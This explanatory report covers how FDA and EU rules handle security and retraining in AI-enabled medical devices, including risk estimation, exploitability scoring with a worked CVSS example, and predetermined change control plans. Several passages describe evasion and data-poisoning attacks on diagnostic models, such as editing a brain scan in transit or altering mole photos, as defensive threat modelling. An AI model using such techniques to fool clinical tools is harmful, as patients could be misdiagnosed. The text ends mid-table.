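# How medical device regulators handle attackers and changing models in AI-enabled devices

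## How medical device regulators judge risk

A medical device is a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, and that does not work mainly in the way a drug does. The term covers tongue depressors, pacemakers, blood tests and standalone software. In an AI-enabled device, a trained model performs at least one function, such as marking a suspected bleed on a brain scan or adjusting an insulin dose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) governs them, except for tests on samples such as blood or tissue, which fall under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746).

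Regulators in the United States and Europe ask the maker to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, not that it never fails. They define risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Two things make this judgment harder for AI-enabled devices. An attacker can deliberately cause a particular failure, and a model that the maker has retrained differs from the one the reviewer examined.

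### Routes to market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how a device reaches the market. Most devices in the lowest class can be sold without an application. For most devices in the middle class, the maker files a 510(k), an application arguing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Many of these applications include no clinical trial. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker files a De Novo request. If FDA grants it, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to the highest class, which includes many implants and life-sustaining machines. The maker must provide reasonable assurance, usually through clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

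In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency like FDA, assess medium- and high-risk devices. National authorities designate these bodies, and device makers hire them. The notified body audits the maker's quality system, examines the technical file and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The maker then puts the CE mark on the device and may sell it across the EU. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and makers of the lowest-risk devices carry it out themselves. When the MDR replaced older directives in 2021, it moved most software that informs diagnosis or treatment into classes that need a notified body.

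### The ISO 14971 method

Whichever route a maker takes, its risk file usually follows ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The American and European systems have also moved closer together on risk management. Since 2 February 2026, FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a companion standard on quality management. Risk management runs through all of that standard's requirements, according to FDA's guidance for makers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026).

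The method distinguishes between harm, hazards and hazardous situations. The current edition of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, an explainer by a consultancy for device makers, gives an example in which a bug in a stand-alone program makes it display the wrong medication and a patient comes to harm. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong drug all fit ISO's definition of a hazard, so the institute reserves the word for the last link in the chain before the hazardous situation, which here is the wrong drug. The hazardous situation is then the patient taking the drug, and the harm might be anaphylactic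 shock.

With the words settled, the maker works through the device. It starts from the intended use and from any misuse it can reasonably foresee, lists the hazards, and traces the sequences of events that could turn each one into a hazardous situation. Then it estimates the probability of harm, P, as a product of two probabilities:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. According to the trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021), many risk analyses leave out P2 and treat every hazardous situation as if it ends in harm, although the patient may well be unhurt. In the medication example, P1 is the probability that the bug appears and nobody notices before the patient takes the drug, while P2 depends on how well the patient tolerates the drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient takes a wrong drug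 once in 100,000 prescriptions and that one in 50 of those patients has a severe reaction. Multiplying these gives a P of one in five million prescriptions.

The maker pairs this probability with a severity, on a scale that might run from passing discomfort to death, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO requires makers to set objective criteria but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, so a reviewer at FDA or a notified body has to judge whether the maker's criteria are sensible.

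If the risk is too high, the maker adds controls. It should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures such as an alarm or an independent check, and only then rely on warnings and training. For example, a pharmacist who checks each prescription lowers P1, and having emergency treatment at hand lowers the severity of a reaction. The maker must also assess any risks the controls create, such as staff learning to ignore an alert that sounds too often. If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, still exceeds the criteria and no other control is practicable, the maker can argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. The maker then judges the residual risk of the device as a whole and, after launch, collects evidence on whether its estimates were right.

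ISO lists data and systems security among the risks that the process covers, along with electricity, radiation and moving parts, so the method applies to attackers too. But P1 is hard to estimate for an attack.

### Random and systematic failure

P1 is easiest to estimate when failures are random, as when a part wears out. A maker can run several hundred pumps until their bearings fail, and the observed failure rate is a fair guide to the next batch. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design or the software. Every copy of the program has the fault from the start and fails whenever the right conditions arise. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary that reproduces international reliability definitions, states that anyone can reproduce a systematic failure by deliberately applying the same conditions, and that software bugs "occur when the input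 data activate them". Engineers use this property to find the cause of a failure, but an attacker can use it to trigger the failure on demand.

*Medical Devices* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), the Indian edition of ISO's guidance on its method for judging risk, has separate headings for hazardous situations caused by random faults, systematic faults and security vulnerabilities. It has another heading for risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

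IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for device software, is the best evidence that device regulation does not simply apply rules made for random failure to software. The first edition, *Medical device software* (2006), required makers to place their software in one of three safety classes according to the worst injury it could contribute to: class A for none, class B for a non-serious injury, and class C for a serious injury or death. The class determined how much design work, documentation and testing the maker had to do. If a software failure could cause a hazard, the probability of that failure "shall be assumed to be 100 percent" because, according to an annex, there was no consensus on how to estimate it with traditional statistics. Only a hardware safeguard, such as a mechanical stop that limits how much a pump can deliver, could lower the class by one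 step.

This rule caused trouble for stand-alone software, which has no hardware to act as a safeguard. The Johner Institute objects that a manufacturer who uses the 100 percent figure in the full risk estimate will rarely arrive at an acceptable risk, however good the software is. It also quotes Georg Heidenreich, who took part in the working group's discussions, as saying that the assumption applied only to the safety class, not to whether a risk was acceptable. Some auditors evidently apply it to acceptability too, since the institute offers arguments to use against them.

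The amended text, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), relaxed the scheme. Makers now classify software by the risk that remains after controls outside it, which can be hardware, an independent software system or a health care procedure. They must still assume a failure probability of 1, but the Johner Institute notes that this assumption is expressly for determining the safety class. In the risk estimate itself, a maker may use a lower figure. The institute suggests that new software built to good practice, with nearly all of its code tested, can claim a defect probability of no more than one in 100 per use case, and that software with a record in the field can claim one in 1,000 or less. This is a consultant's rule of thumb, and the tests and field data behind any such figure sample ordinary use.

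IEC is working on a second edition of IEC 62304. Christian Kaestner, one of its drafters, described the current thinking in a webinar, but stressed that he spoke only for himself and that the wording may change. According to Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, two levels of rigour will replace the three classes. Makers will assume that the software contains defects, but may argue that those defects are not certain to cause failures. If a maker cannot quantify P1, it should assume the highest probability level. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee had worked through almost 1,500 comments on its first draft and was about to issue another, with publication perhaps in 2029. The new edition will expressly cover software that uses machine learning, but the draft scope in *Medical device software*, a consultation page from the British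 standards body BSI, excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics" of AI software.

Since 2006, device standards have not treated software as failing at a steady rate, the way a bearing does. They set how carefully a maker must build software by assuming that it will fail. But the decision on whether a risk is acceptable still depends on P1 and P2. Assuming that software will fail is also weaker than assuming that an attacker will choose how it fails. A maker who treats failure as certain can still count on a radiologist to notice when the program labels a scan "normal" despite an obvious mass. An attacker can look for the wrong label that a radiologist is least likely to question, which makes the radiologist's check less effective than the maker estimated in the risk file.

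### What an attacker does to an error rate

Two kinds of attack on trained models matter most for what follows. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to make the model give the wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the training data to make the resulting model malfunction.

P1 suits errors that occur by chance better than it suits evasion. If a model errs at random on 1 input in 10,000 and receives 1,000 inputs a day, it will make about one error every ten days, and the probability of at least one error on any given day is a little under 10 percent. The maker can then estimate harm per year by multiplying the error rate by the probability that a clinician misses the error and the probability that the patient is harmed as a result.

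Suppose an attacker has found an input on which the model errs and can submit it again. Many devices contain a locked model, which gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version, so that input causes an error every time. Ten attempts in a day cause ten errors, a hundred times the rate expected by chance. The figure of 1 in 10,000 still correctly describes ordinary patients, but it doesn't apply here because the attacker does not choose inputs at random.

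If the maker cuts the error rate tenfold, chance errors fall to one every hundred days, but the attacker can still cause an error on every attempt as long as one usable input remains within reach. The risk from an attacker depends on how hard it is to find such an input and get it into the device, which may mean breaking into a hospital network or tampering with an image on its way from the scanner. The error rate measures neither of these. That is roughly why FDA assesses security by exploitability, meaning how readily an attacker could use a vulnerability, instead of by probability.

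### What retraining does to the evidence

Software updates were known to cause problems well before medical devices used machine learning. IEC's *Medical device software* (consolidated edition, 2015) notes that many incidents in the field relate to service or maintenance, "including inappropriate software updates and upgrades", and treats maintenance as no less important than development. For conventional software, engineers have a well-understood way to handle updates. They change certain lines of code, work out which functions depend on them, and repeat the tests for those functions, while the rest of the evidence remains valid.

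Retraining can change all of a model's parameters, often millions of numbers, while the surrounding code stays the same, so the maker cannot use a list of changed lines to work out which patients will now get a different answer. Repeating the main test is not enough either. Suppose the original model found 950 of 1,000 cancers in the study that the regulator reviewed, and the retrained model also finds 950. The retrained model may miss the same 50 patients or 50 entirely different ones, perhaps mostly from one hospital or age group. The regulator's evidence describes the old model, which is no longer in use. The P1 that the maker estimated for a particular group of patients may now be wrong, along with any control designed around the old model's known weaknesses.

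Adaptive models are difficult to regulate because their behaviour changes after sale, whether the maker retrains them periodically or they learn continuously from new cases. A regulator can require a new application for each significant change, which is slow, or it can authorise a list of future changes along with the device. The FDA does the latter through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

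Locking the model only partly avoids the problem, because its accuracy can still change when patients, equipment or medical practice change. This is called performance drift. For example, a hospital may buy a scanner that produces slightly different images from those in the training data. If that raises the error rate in the example above from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the device goes from making one error every ten days to making one a day.

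## The view that security fits within device risk management

FDA holds that manufacturers can handle attackers with much the same method they use for other risks, provided they do not estimate how probable an attack is. It explains this position most fully in the premarket cybersecurity guidance it issued on 3 February 2026. The guidance applies to any device with software or programmable logic, including devices that contain AI and devices that do not connect to a network.

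### Exploitability instead of probability

Because security failures can be deliberate, FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling. It asks makers to rate exploitability instead. Testers can investigate exploitability by trying to break into a device, but they have no way to test whether criminals will choose to attack it.

FDA applies the same reasoning to ordinary bugs. A maker considering only safety might reasonably leave in a fault that appears occasionally and does little harm. But an attacker could trigger that fault continuously, so FDA asks makers to reassess known, unfixed bugs for security.

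FDA's advice on checksums shows how differently the two assessments can treat the same component. Many devices attach a cyclic redundancy check, a short number computed from the data, to each message. If electrical noise corrupts the message, the number no longer matches and the receiver can reject the message. FDA tells makers not to rely on these checks for security, because an attacker who changes the message can compute a new number to match.

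FDA therefore recommends a safety risk assessment under ISO 14971 and a separate security risk assessment. The security assessment covers indirect harm, such as the theft of a password, which hurts nobody by itself but gives an attacker access to other devices. The two assessments must inform each other, because a control that reduces one kind of risk can increase the other. For example, a login screen on an infusion pump keeps intruders out but may delay a nurse in an emergency.

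FDA refers makers for details to two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body. AAMI TIR57 is a technical report that describes the security process and how it and the safety process affect each other. ANSI/AAMI SW96 is a standard that sets specific requirements for managing security risk throughout a device's life. It uses the ISO 14971 framework, so engineers keep the familiar sequence of analysis, control and residual risk, and add threats and vulnerabilities to the analysis.

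### How FDA arrived at this position

In its 2014 premarket guidance, FDA asked makers to assess the likelihood that someone would exploit a vulnerability. In its 2016 guidance on devices already on the market, however, it acknowledged that the probability of an attack is very hard to estimate. It accepted the usual fallback of assuming a probability of one, but suggested that makers score exploitability instead. If a maker treats every attack as certain, it can rank vulnerabilities only by severity, so a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit ranks no higher than an equally severe one that requires opening the device's case.

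The 2016 guidance also introduced a distinction, which FDA still uses, between controlled and uncontrolled risks. A risk is controlled when the remaining risk of patient harm from a vulnerability is acceptably low, and uncontrolled when existing controls leave it unacceptable. Makers can deal with a controlled risk in a routine update. For an uncontrolled risk, the maker should tell its customers, identify interim protections and have a plan for a fix within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability. It should have tested and distributed the fix within 60 days. FDA does not intend to enforce the usual reporting requirement for the fix if the maker meets both deadlines, knows of no death or serious injury linked to the vulnerability, and belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats.

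FDA issued a much expanded premarket guidance in September 2023, after Congress passed the first cybersecurity law specific to medical devices. In June 2025, FDA added a section, first published in draft in March 2024, on how to comply with that law. The February 2026 edition aligns the text with FDA's new quality rules.

### What a maker submits

When FDA reviews an application, it looks for five security objectives: authenticity (which includes integrity), authorization, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updating. For a tool that reads brain scans, this means that each scan comes unaltered from the hospital's scanner, only permitted staff can change the settings, and the tool works when doctors need it. It also means that the tool's passwords and cryptographic keys stay secret and that the maker can repair the software quickly without giving an attacker a way in. FDA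 leaves the privacy of health records largely to other laws.

The work begins with a threat model, a structured account of who might attack the system, by what route, with what effect, and what stops them. It covers the device's whole life, from the supply chain to disposal. The maker must state its assumptions, and FDA recommends assuming that hospital networks are "inherently hostile", so that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop or replay the data crossing it. A maker that accepts this assumption cannot use the hospital's firewall as a reason to leave a device unprotected. FDA also asks makers to plan for the least secure network they expect the device to run on.

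The maker uses the threat model to list risks and scores each one before and after adding controls. It submits the scoring method, the criteria for accepting a risk and the method for passing security risks into the safety assessment. FDA does not prescribe a scale, but it warns that exploitability tends to rise over a device's life. If a hired tester could break in before launch, attackers will probably find it easier later. The maker should therefore assume the worst case or justify a milder rating for the device's whole life. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US government agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and FDA wants makers to design these out rather than argue that the risk is acceptable.

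The submission also includes a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the device's software components, including open-source code and the software those components depend on. For each component, the maker states whether its supplier still maintains it and when support will end. The maker also lists known vulnerabilities and assesses their safety and security risks. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, hospitals and makers can search the SBOMs for affected devices instead of examining each product.

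FDA asks for diagrams and explanations of the system in at least four "architecture views". One shows the whole system and its connections. Another traces the path of an update from the maker's server to the device, including equipment that the maker does not control. Others follow particular uses, such as programming an implant or sounding an alarm. The remaining view covers harm to multiple patients at once, which calculations for random failure tend to miss. Suppose a ward has 20 bedside monitors and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail that day is 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>, and no maker would plan for it. But in the scenario FDA uses as its example, an attacker who reaches the network they share could restart them all at once, leaving too few nurses to watch every patient.

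FDA recommends that makers test whether the controls work. The tests include fuzz testing, in which testers feed the device malformed or unexpected data, scans for known vulnerabilities, attempts to chain several small flaws into one large one, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. The penetration test report should state who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, what they covered, how long they spent and what they found. If the maker hired an outside firm, FDA asks for the firm's original report. If the maker leaves a finding unfixed, it should explain why.

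Finally, the maker describes who will watch for new vulnerabilities after launch, how often it will retest the device, how quickly it can produce and deliver a patch, and how outside researchers can report problems. FDA also recommends tracking the share of known vulnerabilities that the maker has patched and the time each patch takes to reach devices in use. The amount of documentation depends on the security risk. A thermometer with no connections needs little, while one that sends data to a safety-critical control system needs far more.

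### What section 524B makes compulsory

Most of this is advice, because FDA's guidance is not binding and a maker can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The binding requirements come from section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022 and took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices". These contain software validated, installed or authorised by the maker, can connect to the internet, and have technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. A USB port that a technician uses once a year is enough, even if the maker never intended the device to go online, so most AI-enabled devices probably qualify.

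A maker applying to sell a cyber device must submit a software bill of materials (SBOM) and a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinating disclosure with the people who report them. It must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems, such as the update server, are secure. As part of this duty, it must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it can justify, and critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The law builds on the distinction FDA drew in 2016 but omits the 30-day and 60-day limits. Failing to maintain these processes or provide these patches is a prohibited act.

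Threat models, exploitability scores, architecture views and penetration tests remain recommendations, but a maker would be unwise to treat them as optional because FDA considers cybersecurity when it decides whether a device is safe and effective. FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the maker cannot supply adequate test data, FDA would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to its predicate, and the maker could not sell it by that route. FDA would reach this finding because the maker had not shown that the alarms are reliable, even though it had broken no rule about encryption.

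These duties begin when a maker submits an application to FDA, so a device cleared in 2019 is not subject to section 524B until its maker changes it enough to need a new application.

### Scoring one threat

Many makers start rating exploitability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method that the software industry uses to score vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Its designers had ordinary computer systems in mind, and analysts scoring the same medical device can easily disagree about what its categories mean in clinical use. FDA therefore commissioned MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, to write a rubric for medical devices. The rubric gives analysts a series of questions for each part of the score, with clinical examples. In 2020 FDA qualified it as a tool that makers can use in their submissions.

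CVSS version 3, on which MITRE based the rubric, calculates exploitability from four ratings:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The attack vector is the distance from which the attack works, from anywhere on a network down to physical contact. Attack complexity covers conditions outside the attacker's control. The other two ratings cover what access the attacker must already have and whether someone else must act, such as by opening a file. Each rating has a fixed weight, and a higher weight means an easier attack. The resulting score is not a probability, so an attack with a score of 3 is not necessarily three times as likely as one with a score of 1.

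An invented example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. Scanners send it image files over the hospital network, and it accepts any correctly formatted file from any machine. In the threat model, an attacker intercepts a scan on its way to the tool, edits out the bleed and sends it on. The tool finds nothing, so it doesn't move the scan up the queue. The radiologist will eventually see the unaltered original, but only after the routine scans ahead of it. The maker rates harm on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic, and rates this harm as critical, which means permanent impairment or a threat to life.

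The attack works across the network (0.85), requires no account on the tool (0.85) and needs nobody else's help (0.85). CVSS normally rates complexity as high (0.44) when the attacker must first get between two machines. FDA assumes the adversary already controls the network, which removes that obstacle, so the rating falls to low (0.77). Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9, the highest possible value.

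CVSS adds a separate figure for technical impact, which here is 3.6 because the attacker can falsify the images but does not steal data or shut the tool down. After rounding up, the overall score is 7.5, which CVSS classes as high. Without FDA's assumption, it would have been 5.9, or medium.

As a control, the maker now has each scanner sign its images with a cryptographic key, and the tool rejects any file without a valid signature. The signature also covers the patient's identity and the time of the scan, so an attacker cannot replay an old, clean scan under a new name. An attacker now needs administrator access to a scanner to forge an image, so the weight for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.27.

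| | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | High (0.27) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Technical impact | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Overall CVSS score | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Severity of patient harm | Critical | Critical |
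| Decision under the maker's criteria | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

The decision in the last row depends on the maker's own criteria. In this example, the maker accepts a critical harm only if exploitability is below 1.5. That cut-off is invented, and a reviewer could ask why it is not 1.0. The severity stays the same throughout because an untreated bleed does the patient the same harm however difficult the attack was.

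Before release, a penetration tester tries to get unsigned, altered and replayed files past the check. The maker includes the result in the safety assessment and finds that the check has created a new hazard. If a scanner's certificate expires, the tool will reject genuine scans and stop flagging bleeds. The maker therefore adds an alert for rejected files and makes sure they still reach the radiologist. If a researcher later publishes an easy way to take over that model of scanner, the exploitability score rises, the risk may become uncontrolled, and the maker has to provide a patch without waiting for its next regular update.

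This example shows the method at its best, turning a vague worry about hackers into a specific weakness, a control and a test, without requiring an estimate of how many attackers are interested in brain scans. But all of the improvement comes from protecting the file. The score would fall from 7.5 to 4.9 even if the model inside the tool could be fooled by changing a handful of pixels.

### How far the method reaches the model

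In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions, with a cybersecurity section that names seven risks. The first four are data poisoning, evasion, model inversion or stealing, and data leakage. In model inversion or stealing, an attacker uses forged or altered data to work out details of a model or copy it. In data leakage, an attacker gains access to sensitive data used in training or operation. The other three are overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely and performs poorly on new patients), bias and performance drift. These three can happen without an attacker, but FDA is concerned that someone could cause them deliberately, for example by shifting the input data slightly over time.

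FDA would ask makers to add anything specific to AI to their threat model, risk assessment and other security documents, and to include an architecture view that covers the AI. It would also ask them to explain how their testing addresses the model's risks, with fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum. FDA suggests countering poisoning by checking and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. It suggests countering evasion with strict input checks and adversarial training, in which developers include deliberately altered examples in the training data so the model learns to handle them. FDA notes that this can reduce accuracy and wants makers to explain how they manage the trade-off.

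Some of the advice does not match the threats well. FDA lists watermarking among the measures against forged data that skews a model, and describes it as a way to prove who owns the model. That may help in a dispute over a stolen copy, but it does not keep bad data out.

The draft was not yet final at the start of October 2026. For fiscal year 2026, FDA had put the final version on its B-list of guidance to publish if resources permit. It moved the document up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Until FDA finalises it, device makers have a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and the final cybersecurity guidance does not list poisoning or evasion among its threats.

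Critics can object that conventional controls protect files and networks but not what a model has learned. Some of the people who write the industry's guidance share this worry. TechNation, a magazine for hospital equipment technicians, recounts an anecdote from Pat Baird of Philips, who co-chaired AAMI's committee on AI. Someone changed 13 pixels in a photograph, and image-recognition software classified it as a toaster, with even more confidence than before. This is evasion, because it alters an input to a finished model, though TechNation presents it as data poisoning. Baird and his colleagues thought the industry had controls for the more traditional problems with machine learning, but they were concerned about the new ones.

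The weakness is easiest to see when the attacker has legitimate access. A user of an app that assesses photographs of moles may want a particular diagnosis, perhaps to support an insurance claim, and can alter the skin or the picture before submitting it. The app will still correctly confirm that the photograph came from the user's account and that nobody changed it in transit. FDA itself warns that cryptographic authentication verifies the integrity of data but not its validity. Poisoning raises the same problem, because a hash can show that a training image is the one the hospital sent, but not that the hospital labelled it correctly.

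The minimum tests have a similar gap. Fuzz testing is mainly used to find malformed or unexpected inputs that a program handles badly, but an adversarial example can be a well-formed image that the program processes without crashing or reporting an error. Strict input checks may accept it for the same reason. A penetration tester could try to fool the model, but only if the maker includes that in the scope of the test. An SBOM would list the software library that runs the model, but FDA defines an SBOM as an inventory of software components and their dependencies, with no mention of training data.

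Retraining exposes another gap. When a maker applies to change a device it already sells, FDA asks for less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Its examples include an algorithm change that does not affect the architecture, software structure or connectivity. FDA does not mention trained models in that passage, and it may have had conventional algorithms in mind. But retraining often fits the description, and it can introduce poisoned data or make the model vulnerable to inputs that the old version handled correctly. FDA does say that it will consider known security concerns for any type of change, so a reviewer can still ask about them.

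FDA has a good reply to much of this. An attacker who wants to fool a model in a hospital usually has to get an altered image to it first, so access controls make the attack harder even if the model remains easy to fool. In the brain-scan example, signing the images stopped attackers who controlled the network but not a scanner. FDA's definition of exploitability also covers the ease and technical means of an attack and isn't limited to CVSS, so a maker can include the effort needed to find an input that fools the model. The draft guidance would push makers in that direction by asking them to justify their tests against the model's own risks.

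A more specific document, AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), known as CR515, now covers threats that arise from developing and using machine learning, as distinct from those facing all medical devices. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, describes CR515's advice on threat modelling as detailed. AAMI says the committee wrote it to fill gaps in industry guidance, and chose a consensus report over a lengthier format because the matter was urgent. FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards effective 19 February 2026, about two weeks after issuing the cybersecurity guidance. The trade magazine 24x7 expects this recognition to influence how makers justify their security controls and to give hospitals a reference for checking vendors' claims.

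The reply is strongest for attacks that have to cross a network and weakest for those that arrive through an authorised user or data supplier, where there is no intruder to keep out. It also leaves open how much resistance to attack is enough, which someone has to decide because adversarial training makes a model harder to fool without removing every input that would fool it. In conventional security, by contrast, a maker can often remove a vulnerability by correcting a few lines of code and then show that the attack no longer works. FDA would have makers explain their choices about resistance, but its draft sets no level that a model must reach.

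## The view that changes to a learning device can be approved in advance

Retraining a model can change its accuracy and its resistance to attack. Under FDA's ordinary rules, a maker must file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that wanted to retrain every three months might therefore have to file four times a year. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker files once, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and FDA reviews this plan along with the device. If FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release any update that stays within it and passes the tests.

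The argument for approving changes in advance starts from the harm a known weakness causes while a better version waits. Suppose a stroke-detection tool misses more strokes on scans from one brand of scanner because few of its training images came from that brand. The maker fixes the problem by retraining the model with more images. Under the ordinary rules, hospitals with those scanners keep using the worse model until the maker prepares an application and FDA reviews it. The maker might even decide that a small improvement isn't worth an application.

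According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker should generate the same evidence for each update that it would otherwise have submitted, and keep it in its own records. But FDA judges the test and the pass mark before anyone runs the test, and the maker decides whether each update has passed. The approach therefore works only if FDA can tell in advance what kinds of change are safe to allow, and if the tests catch bad updates.

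### From discussion paper to law

FDA first proposed approving changes in advance in an April 2019 discussion paper. A maker would submit "pre-specifications" listing the changes it planned and an "algorithm change protocol" explaining how it would keep the device safe as it made them. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, pointed out that FDA had proposed no specific design or requirements for the protocol, even though it was the agency's main tool for keeping updates safe.

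Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, when it also passed the cybersecurity requirements in section 524B. Under section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker doesn't need a new 510(k), or a supplement to a premarket approval, for a change consistent with a plan FDA has cleared or approved. The section covers all kinds of devices, not only those with AI. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA may also require performance standards for the changes, labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

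Section 515C also restricts which version of a device with a PCCP can serve as a predicate. A rival must compare its own product with the version FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, a version FDA had never examined could become the standard for the next product. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that little had changed between the two, apart from a wider scope that covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. FDA issued the version now in force on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). A plan still has the same three parts, according to *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control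 Plan* (FDA, 2025): a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by two lawyers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), notes that the new version also explains when a change still needs an application.

Other regulators have also backed such plans. In October 2023 FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published five joint principles for them. A maker should limit its plan to specific changes within the device's original intended use, let risk guide the plan throughout, support it with evidence, be open with users about changes and their effects, and manage the device over its whole life. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the regulators want changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. Each regulator still decides how much loss of accuracy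 to tolerate. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, has since finalised a document on how its members might adopt such plans. The EU's AI Act has its own exception for changes defined in advance.

### What goes into a plan

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it expects afterwards, and says how often it expects to update the device. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, a maker could propose to retrain on more scans from the same patient population, to cut false alarms by a stated amount while keeping sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition whom the device correctly flags) within two percentage points of the original. A promise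 to "improve the model with new data" would be too vague.

The modification protocol is the longest part, because it has to stand in for the evidence FDA would normally review. It has four components.

**Data management.** The maker explains where new data will come from, whether they represent the patients who will use the device, and who decides the correct answer for each case, called the reference standard. For a lung scan, this might be the agreed diagnosis of several specialists. The maker must keep test data away from the people developing the model, or they may tune it to do well on those particular patients. FDA asks how the maker will prevent this if it reuses test data. It also asks how the maker will stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data, a risk that matters more when retraining is routine.

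The maker identifies which parts of the software retraining may change, from a few coefficients to the whole structure of a neural network, and justifies any change to the structure. It also says whether a certain amount of new data, a fixed date or signs of drift will trigger retraining.

**Performance evaluation.** The maker sets out the study design, accuracy measures, statistical tests and pass mark before it sees any results. FDA recommends testing the updated device against both the original and the most recent version. The maker should check that a gain in sensitivity doesn't come with too large a loss of specificity, and should test high-risk patient groups separately.

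**Update procedures.** The maker explains how it will deliver updates to devices, what it will tell users, and how it will watch for problems afterwards. FDA asks whether the maker could return devices to an earlier version. It also asks whether the maker will rerun old patient data through the new model and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters for their care.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of the changes. The maker compares the original device with a version containing each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. In a hypothetical case, a more sensitive alarm and support for a noisier sensor might each add a few false alarms a day. Nurses might tolerate either change alone but start ignoring the alarm if the maker introduced both.

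FDA has to find the device safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to its predicate, taking into account every change listed in the plan. If FDA and the maker can't agree on the plan, the maker can withdraw it and FDA can then authorise the device without it. A maker will generally need a new application to change the plan later.

### Which changes qualify

FDA names three kinds of change that may be suitable for approval in advance. A maker can improve accuracy by retraining on new data of the same type. It can change the device's inputs, for example by supporting another model of scanner or adding the patient's age. It can also make certain changes to how the device is used, such as authorising it for a particular group within the original patient population after collecting more data on that group.

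The law rules out changes that take a device outside its intended use. FDA also thinks it would struggle to judge in advance most changes to the indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients a device is for. FDA allows exceptions, such as a change specifying that the device can work with an additional component. A change that suits a plan for one device may be too risky for another.

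FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, including these:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
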